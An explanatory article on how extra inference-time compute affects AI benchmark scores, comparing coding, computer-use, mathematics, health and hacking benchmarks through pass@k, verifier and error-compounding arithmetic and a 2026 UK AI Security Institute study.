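# How inference-time compute scaling affects different task types in AI benchmarks

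## What is inference-time compute, and which benchmarks are at issue?

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Models often score higher on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare them, when allowed to reason for longer, take more steps or make several attempts. The gain is large on some types of task and close to zero on others. One claim is that extra inference-time compute helps more with coding than with computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

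Forecasters care about the claim because, if it is true, they could use it to predict which scores will rise fastest as developers let their models compute more. Between November 2024 and January 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, including one for coding and one for computer use. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the answers and found that some respondents had expected very high coding scores because they thought the tasks especially suited to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Someone who thinks this way might expect coding scores to rise faster than computer-use scores, and perhaps expect AI to automate software work before office work. These predictions can be wrong even if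 the claim is true, because scores also depend on new training, better software around the model and changes to the benchmark itself, and a score already near the maximum has little room to rise.

### Training, inference and tokens

Training happens once per model and sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output, by adjusting them over enormous amounts of text and, later, practice problems. Inference is every use of the model afterwards. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token takes another pass of computation through the weights, so on a short question, a model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering does roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 200.

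Evaluators therefore tend to measure inference-time compute in tokens, a convenient but somewhat crude measure. A token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. Models also split text into tokens differently. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *SWE-bench* that the same text is 42% longer on average in Llama's tokens than in GPT-4's. The total includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent, a model that acts in repeated steps, rereads its instructions and the record of its earlier steps at each new step, so its total token count grows much faster than the text it writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 250 turns on one coding benchmark use about 16 million tokens.

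### Ways to spend more on one task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a small bug as a sample task. In SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra, the function `kernS` turns text into a formula. It crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it tried to read a variable named `kern` before that variable had a value. The model receives the bug report and the library's code, and has to write a patch.

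A model uses the least compute if it writes the patch straight away. It can use more by reasoning longer first, going through the function line by line, looking for the path on which `kern` never gets a value, and checking whether its planned fix would break other inputs. If it has a terminal, it can also take more steps. It runs `kernS` on the failing text, reads the error, edits the file, runs it again, then runs the library's existing tests and fixes whatever the edit broke. Each command adds tokens, as does the output the model then reads. Longer reasoning and more steps are both serial scaling, which means using more compute within a single attempt. Evaluators cap this compute with a token budget (the most tokens a model may use on a task) or a step limit (the most actions it may take).

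Parallel scaling spends the compute on several independent attempts instead. Ten fresh runs on the `kernS` bug would yield ten patches, not all alike, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. When the answer is short, such as a number, a majority vote can choose among the attempts. Patches seldom match word for word, so choosing among them takes a verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one), a proof checker or another model. The `kernS` report includes an input that triggers the crash, so it is easy to build a crude verifier that runs the patched code on that input and rejects any patch that still fails. A surviving patch may still be wrong, because the benchmark's own tests, which the model never sees, check other things too.

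Two measures keep single and repeated attempts apart. The share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt is pass@1; the share that at least one of *k* attempts solves is pass@k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Pass@k counts the task as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even if nobody could have picked out the correct one, so it is an upper limit on what selecting among the attempts can achieve. An engineer fixing a real bug has no hidden tests to show which patch is correct. This is why Binksmith and colleagues refused to count a reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's o3 model, which they took to be a best-of-five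 result.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, determines how much of this is possible. OpenAI compared published results for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, and found that it scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant files and 28.3% with the best one. Because the model was the same, a low benchmark score may reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

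### Reading a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots a benchmark score against inference-time compute. An evaluator can draw one by repeating the test at several budgets, or can give each attempt one large budget and note the token count at which it first succeeded, which is what McFadyen and colleagues did. The compute axis is usually logarithmic: each equal distance along it stands for multiplication by the same number, so 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens lie evenly spaced. A straight line on such a plot has the form

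$$S = a + b\,\log_{10} C,$$

where $S$ is the score, $C$ the compute and $b$ the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. To raise the score by $d$ points one has to multiply the compute by $10^{d/b}$, wherever one starts.

Suppose a model scores 40% with 100,000 tokens per task, and the slope $b$ is 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. It reaches 50% with a million tokens and 60% with ten million. The first ten points require 900,000 extra tokens per task and the next ten require nine million, although the line looks equally steep throughout on a logarithmic scale. With a slope of 2, the first ten points would require 100,000 times the compute, which is impractical. A modest-looking difference in slope between coding and computer use would therefore mean a large difference in the compute needed for the same gain. The line can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed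 100%, and the slope measured on any benchmark depends on which part of the curve the budget covers. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below one point per tenfold increase, measured at the top of their budget, as weak remaining growth.

### From chain-of-thought prompting to o3

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that a large model did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems if its prompt contained a few examples with the reasoning written out. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model now long out of date, set the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. PaLM improved without retraining, by writing more before it answered.

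OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens the approaches that work. It also plots o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose with both training compute and inference-time compute. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% with a vote among 64 attempts and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

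The same announcement contains an early sign that some task types gain more than others from extra inference-time compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its score on the biology questions fell slightly. In programming, the way submissions were chosen made a large difference. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The model scored 213 points when tests and a learned scoring function chose what to submit, while random choice would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without a selection strategy, because the contest's grader identified the best submissions.

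OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times the compute. That is roughly five points per tenfold increase in compute, though two measurements cannot show whether the gain is constant. On the FrontierMath problems, the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning as well as the inference budget, so this rise does not isolate the effect of either. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. At the end of 2026, reasoning models routinely work as agents, increasingly through a terminal (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, *Terminal Agents*, 2026), so the output of each command feeds the next round of reasoning.

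### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark when forecasters made their predictions for 2025. Jimenez and colleagues built the original SWE-bench from 2,294 real issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) in 12 Python projects. To make the Verified version, OpenAI had professional developers screen a large sample of these for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 because some tests were faulty and solutions had leaked into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similar set of tasks that newer studies of inference-time compute use.

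Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks. The model has to complete a whole job at the command line of an isolated Linux environment, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains. The jobs fall into 16 categories, including security, data science and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). RE-Bench measures how far AI can automate AI research. It comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. The RE-Bench record at the end of 2024 came from parallel scaling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts of 30 minutes at each task, and only the best one counted.

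*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. FrontierMath consists of original problems across the main branches of modern mathematics, designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and sent human reviewers only those that the leading models of the time had failed. OpenAI's HealthBench differs in having no single right answers. According to the news site TechRound, each conversation is scored against its own checklist, with up to 10 points for meeting a criterion and penalties for misleading advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped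 develop HealthBench, which includes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations.

OSWorld (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) tests computer use. The model takes the screen as input and sends mouse and keyboard actions to a virtual machine, with a limit of 15 steps in the original experiments. Computer science students completed about 72% of the tasks. Most runs now leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, and a review by Epoch AI found that many of the rest need little use of the mouse.

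| Benchmark | Tasks | Example | Scoring | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues from Python projects | Stop `kernS` from crashing on `(2*x)/(x-1)` | Hidden unit tests for the fix and for existing functions must all pass | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 command-line jobs | Compile code or configure a system | A test suite checks that the job is complete | *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* |
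| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended machine-learning problems | Make a program for a graphics chip run faster | Performance on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1; higher scores are possible | Epoch AI |
| Cybench | 40 hacking tasks | Get past the one-time-password check on a practice web server | 1 for finding a secret string (the "flag"), otherwise 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
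| FrontierMath | Hundreds of mathematics problems | An original problem that takes a specialist hours or days | A program checks the answer | Binksmith and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects | How many paired tendons does a certain small bone in hummingbirds support? | Another model compares the answer with the known one | Phan and colleagues |
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | Reply to a user with a chest-pain scare | Another model applies the physicians' checklist and gives a score from 0 to 1 | TechRound |
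| OSWorld | 369 tasks in desktop and web applications | "Make a duplicate of the last two slides" | A script inspects the final state of the machine | Epoch AI |

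## Why would extra computation help one kind of task more than another?

Whether extra computation raises a benchmark score depends on why the model fails. Researchers expect it to help most when answers are easy to check, when the model gets feedback as it works, and when it can try another approach or correct a mistake. They expect it to help less when the model lacks a fact it needs, misreads the screen, misses the button it tries to click, or has already done something it can't undo.

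### Making several attempts

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$, pass@10 is $1-0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$.

A model that solves 20% of a benchmark's tasks with one attempt each has a pass@10 of about 0.89 only if every task is equally hard for it. Suppose instead that the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.4 and can't solve the other half at all. It still scores 20% with one attempt per task, so a forecaster who knows only that score can't tell the two benchmarks apart. With ten attempts, it solves nearly all of the first half, since $1-0.6^{10} = 0.99$, and none of the rest, so pass@10 is about 0.50.

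Real benchmarks look more like the second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, pass@10 would be 96%, but it was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Extra attempts can help even on a task that a model almost never solves, as long as its chance of success is above zero. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 10% chance of solving it within ten attempts, 63% within a hundred and over 99.9% within a thousand. If a benchmark's tasks range from easy to extremely hard, each tenfold increase in attempts makes a few more of them likely to be solved. The benchmark's scaling curve can then look straight on a logarithmic axis, although the curve for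 any single task does not.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports curves of roughly this shape with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B had a pass@1 of 0.02% and a pass@10,000 of 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%.

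### Choosing among the attempts

Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to find the correct patches. Without those tests, generating more patches and picking one at random doesn't help. If each attempt has a 0.2 probability of being correct, so does a randomly picked patch, whether there are ten to choose from or a thousand.

Extra attempts make a majority vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often, so they help only when that answer is right. Brown and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried to pick the right answers by voting and with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. The largest improvement they got over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

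Now suppose there is a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts 8 of the 80 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right in 20 cases out of 28, or 71% of the time. More generally, if the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $f$, it accepts an attempt with probability $s = p + f(1-p)$. Iyengar proves that a random choice among the accepted answers from $N$ attempts is correct with probability

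$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and the fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is right. More attempts raise only the bracketed term. In the example, success rises from 20% with one attempt to 58% with five and 69% with ten, but it never exceeds 71%. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, this ceiling would be 96%. The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks because more of the attempts are wrong, which gives the verifier more wrong answers to accept by mistake. With $p = 0.02$ and the original verifier, the ceiling is 17%.

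A verifier can work better when answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Formal mathematics benefits most from this gap, because a proof checker rejects every wrong proof, however many the model submits. Code is also fairly easy to check by running it, but tests miss some faults and sometimes reject correct code. Brown and colleagues found that the test suites for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same patch. Checking an answer to the question about hummingbird tendons in Humanity's Last Exam takes about as much anatomical knowledge as giving one. A panel of other models may not help either. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges.

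Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much ordinary unit tests miss. They ran more thorough tests on solutions that had passed the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the more thorough ones. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

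They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when accepting a wrong solution carries a penalty. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show why. On each attempt, the model has an 87% chance of solving an easy task and a 13% chance of solving a hard one. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the tests pass a quarter of the model's wrong solutions. The first attempt therefore has a 56% chance of producing a correct solution and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, raising the probability from 42% to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. On the third attempt, a wrong solution that passes (21%) is more likely than a correct one (15%).

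Newer results on real software issues are more encouraging. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano et al., 2026), GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight solved 79.0%. When models critiqued and compared the patches without access to the hidden tests, their choices solved 76.4%, achieving more than three quarters of the possible gain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a smaller gain on the same benchmark. Three models each made one attempt per task, with an average score of 76.1%. Choosing the best attempt for each task would have scored 84.4%. A verifier model's choices scored 78.2%, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain.

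Part of the difference may come from how much context the verifier has. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches from another model fixed and showed the verifier choosing among them more of the surrounding code. It then recovered 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%. Weaker models also have more to gain from a good choice among their attempts. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports 16 attempts per task by two small open models. For the weaker one, a random choice solved 22.6% of the tasks, and a perfect choice would have solved 51.4%.

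### Feedback during the work

Feedback during an attempt can help the model work out what to change, while a verifier that checks only the finished attempt can just signal that it should start again. For example, when `kernS` crashes, the error message names the variable that has no value, which narrows the search far more than a report that a patch failed.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, argue that longer thinking only reorganizes the information an agent already has, while another action can bring in new information. An agent booking a hotel, for example, has to open the reviews to learn what they say. They tested this on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. An agent built on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, solved about 23% of 62 tasks. When the researchers told it to reconsider each time it declared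 a task finished, it took more steps and solved at least 28%. Using the same amount of compute to think longer before each action, or to vote among several possible actions, gained less than 3%. The five-point gain is about three tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Asking the agent to reconsider too many times made it change correct answers into wrong ones.

Feedback can help even when it only tells the model whether its answer was right. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. The researchers suspect that a benchmark's subject matters less than whether it lets the model search, revise, use tools or check its own work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of the length of tasks agents can complete,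 offers similar evidence from transcripts of failed runs. Newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but still struggled where there was no clear feedback.

Correction also works better when the first attempt is nearly right. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often Google's PaLM 2 solved them. They compared independent attempts with a chain of revisions, in which the model saw its earlier answers and tried to improve on them. Revision alone worked best on the easier problems. A mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones, presumably because a model that starts with the wrong approach needs a different one. On problems the model could sometimes solve, giving it extra inference-time compute could beat using a model about 14 times as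 large, but on the hardest problems the extra compute did almost nothing.

Asking the models of 2024 to correct themselves seldom worked, so Snell and colleagues had to train theirs to revise. Even then, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, and the researchers needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions. Reasoning models now do much of this revising within a single chain of reasoning, but the best way to use extra compute still depends on the problem's difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies across eight open models and found that the best one depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

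### Errors over many steps

Agents often need dozens of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$ and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes a task of $t$ steps with probability $r^t$. A 30-step task succeeds 40% of the time at 97% reliability per step and 74% of the time at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the task length at which the success rate drops to one half, $\ln 0.5/\ln r$. This is about 23 steps at 97% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

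Longer reasoning helps an agent only if it removes the kind of error the agent is making. Suppose a task has 30 independent steps that must all succeed, and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, so it completes the task 40% of the time. If two thirds of its errors come from bad planning and the rest from missed clicks, reasoning that removes every planning error raises the success rate to 99% per step and 74% for the whole task. If planning causes only a sixth of the errors, removing them all raises those rates to 97.5% and 47%.

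Sinha and colleagues built a task on which reasoning does remove the errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named the words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. Earlier mistakes caused part of this decline. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record, the model's later answers got worse. This effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. In another test, large models without written reasoning could add up no more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5 could add up 2,176. Majority voting helped only slightly, so serial scaling helped far more than parallel scaling here.

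It is less clear how well the simple formula describes agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate fits METR's results fairly well. Under a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. He took the fit as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates plotted against task length cannot settle whether it does. The failure rate may appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others, the same problem that made 0.89 the wrong estimate of pass@10. Zhao's own experiments also suggest that step reliability is not a fixed property of a model. Two open reasoning models made more mistakes on the same opening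 steps when those steps belonged to a task twice as long, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the increase.

The sum changes a great deal if the agent can catch its mistakes. Let $d$ be the share of mistakes that it notices and undoes before trying the step again. Each try ends in success, with probability $r$, in a mistake that stays, with probability $(1-r)(1-d)$, or in a mistake that the agent undoes. In the last case it tries again, so the step finally succeeds with probability

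$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-d)}.$$

This is the same fraction as in the formula for choosing among attempts, except that uncorrected mistakes replace the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and catches and undoes 90% of its mistakes, it completes a 30-step task 91% of the time, compared with 40% if it corrects none. This takes only about 3% more step attempts, plus the computation for checking and undoing. Repeating the whole task would require five attempts and a perfect verifier to get a similar result.

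Checking every step may still be wasteful. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a system that picks out a few of a coding agent's decisions and compares alternative actions. Checking 3.43% of the steps raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the original cost. Checking every step cost much more without a consistent gain.

Some mistakes can't be undone. An agent can restore a file it edited badly, but it can't recall a payment or, usually, an email. If a third of the mistakes in the last example were permanent, the success rate would fall from 91% to 69%. Making several attempts and having a verifier choose the best is also impractical when each attempt has a lasting effect, such as buying a plane ticket. A benchmark that runs in a virtual machine can reset everything between attempts, so it may show a larger gain than users would get. Sinha and colleagues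 also see promise in self-correction where mistakes are easy to undo, but they did not test this, and the case for this mechanism rests mostly on arithmetic.

### Missing knowledge and misread screens

Snell and colleagues expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. They chose MATH for that reason, so their results don't test the idea. Brown and colleagues found a more direct example in the Pythia models, which solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training included less code. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call such gaps blind spots. If a model never proposes a correct answer to some tasks, pass@k levels off below 100%, however many attempts it makes.

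Questions that depend on recall should gain little from extra computation if the model has no tools. A model that can search the web or read a manual may be able to find the facts it lacks, in which case extra steps help where extra thinking would not. McFadyen and colleagues mention missing knowledge as one possible reason why larger budgets did so little on HealthBench, along with the grading method and the scaffold they used.

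A misread screen is similar to a missing fact, because any further reasoning starts from the same misreading. A model may also choose the right button but click beside it, as often happened in early OSWorld runs. Thinking longer about which button to press doesn't make the click more accurate. Repeated attempts help if the misses are random, but not if the model misjudges the position in the same way each time. Looking at the screen again after the click may help more, since it can show that nothing happened.

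### Predictions for coding and computer use

Taken together, the mechanisms favor coding, but not equally for every way of using the compute.

| Mechanism | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Checking finished work | Gains from repeated attempts, because the agent can run the code and write tests | Smaller gains, because few tasks come with a test, although some results are easy to see on the screen |
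| Feedback during the work | Gains from extra steps, because error messages often show where the fault is | Gains from extra steps, because each action brings a new screen, although the screen may not show that the action was wrong |
| Search and correction | Gains from comparing different patches and revising the best | Gains from exploring menus and pages, if the step limit allows it |
| Missing knowledge | Little obstacle when the code and its documentation are at hand | Some obstacle in unfamiliar programs, although the agent can explore them |
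| Perception and clicking | Almost no obstacle, because code is text | A limit on what longer reasoning can achieve |
| Actions that can't be undone | Rare, because developers keep earlier versions of their files | More common in real use, with messages, purchases and deletions |

Extra computation should most clearly help coding agents more than agents that work through the screen when it is used for longer reasoning before each action or for parallel attempts. A coding agent can test its reasoning within seconds and compare ten patches on the same failing input. An agent that works through the screen may misread a button, and then even sound reasoning can lead to the wrong action. It also needs a separate copy of the machine for each parallel attempt.

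The case for extra steps is much stronger in computer use. The information an agent needs is often behind a menu or further down a page, so an agent with too few steps can fail without making any mistake. The original OSWorld experiments stopped after 15 steps, which left little room to explore or to notice and undo a mistake. Improvements in reliability also matter more on long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 97% to 99% adds two points to the success rate on a one-step task and 34 points on a 30-step task, so reasoning that removes a modest share of the errors could raise computer-use scores considerably.

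The balance can also change as models improve. Once a model reads screens and clicks accurately, planning causes a larger share of its remaining errors, so longer reasoning can help more. Some computer-use tasks also need little clicking. An agent that can do the job by typing commands in a terminal gets readable error messages and results it can check with a script, just as it does when writing code.

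## What happens when the same models get larger budgets on different benchmarks?

To compare how much different tasks gain from extra computation, researchers need to run the same models with the same scaffold at several budgets on each benchmark. Published scores rarely allow this comparison, because each benchmark has its own scaffold and limits. McFadyen and colleagues came closest in June 2026. They found that larger budgets raised scores considerably on mathematics and expert questions but hardly at all on health conversations. On software tasks, the measured gain was small or large depending on the starting budget.

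### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model worked on 86 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 12 FrontierMath problems, 100 HealthBench "Hard" conversations and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers left out multiple-choice questions because a model that can answer repeatedly could try each option in turn.

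The budget per attempt was 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million for the other three. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, it received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. Either way, it could keep submitting new answers, up to 999. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarized the older part and continued. An attempt ended early if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

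McFadyen and colleagues also reused earlier results on hacking. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks, similar to those in Cybench, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. Most of these models were not among the six in the main experiment, so the hacking results are only roughly comparable with the others.

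A task counted as solved once the model submitted a correct answer, even if it had no feedback and later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The scaling curves can therefore never fall. They show the results for a user who could always pick the best answer in an attempt. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers.

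### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers estimated a usual budget for each benchmark from published evaluations, then measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own limit. For the two software benchmarks, published budgets vary widely, and the researchers measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Increase | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
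|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains in points are large for mathematics and expert questions and very small for software tasks, but the budgets also grew by different amounts. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam rose 78-fold, while the budget for Terminal-Bench rose by less than half. The last column corrects for this by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget. For Humanity's Last Exam, this gives $11.9/\log_{10} 78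 \approx 6.3$.

On this measure, Terminal-Bench moves from third place to second, ahead of Humanity's Last Exam. The 9.2 figure is rough because it extrapolates a small gain over a short range to a tenfold increase. Still, all six models were improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were nearly flat at the top of its range, and scores on HealthBench were flat over the widest range.

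The gains also varied widely between models, as the ± figures show. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. At the largest budgets, newer models did better on every benchmark except HealthBench, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more consistently, and less because they used fewer tokens. An average over six models of different ages may therefore understate what the newest one can do with a large budget.

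The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the five. With 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

A curve can be flat because the model stopped well before using its token budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, long before it had used the ten million tokens available. Repeated answers also ended 98% of the attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a substantial share of attempts, 34%, used the whole budget.

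### Why the same institute also reports 25% for software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also described these results in a blog post, *More compute, more capability* (2026). It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. That seems to contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

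The two results differ mainly because they start from different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that published evaluations allow the equivalent of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The blog's budgets start near the bottom of these ranges, and those in the table above start at the top. Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, so a typical task in an ordinary run probably gets far fewer tokens.

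The blog doesn't specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or percentage points, but it is presumably relative. The same sentence gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens. The average score on that benchmark rose by only 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, or 15.5 points in the attempts with feedback, so it could not have risen by 22 points between 1 million and 5 million. The 22% must therefore be relative, unless AISI averaged over different models. The six models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at large budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from 53% to 66%.

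FrontierMath gained 11.7 points over the same range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Software therefore gains about as much as mathematics when starting from 1 million tokens, but almost nothing when starting from the largest published budgets.

The length of the tasks may explain much of this. On hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled human would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. If this holds more widely, a benchmark's curve should be steepest where the budget becomes large enough for many of its tasks, and flatter once only a few long ones remain.

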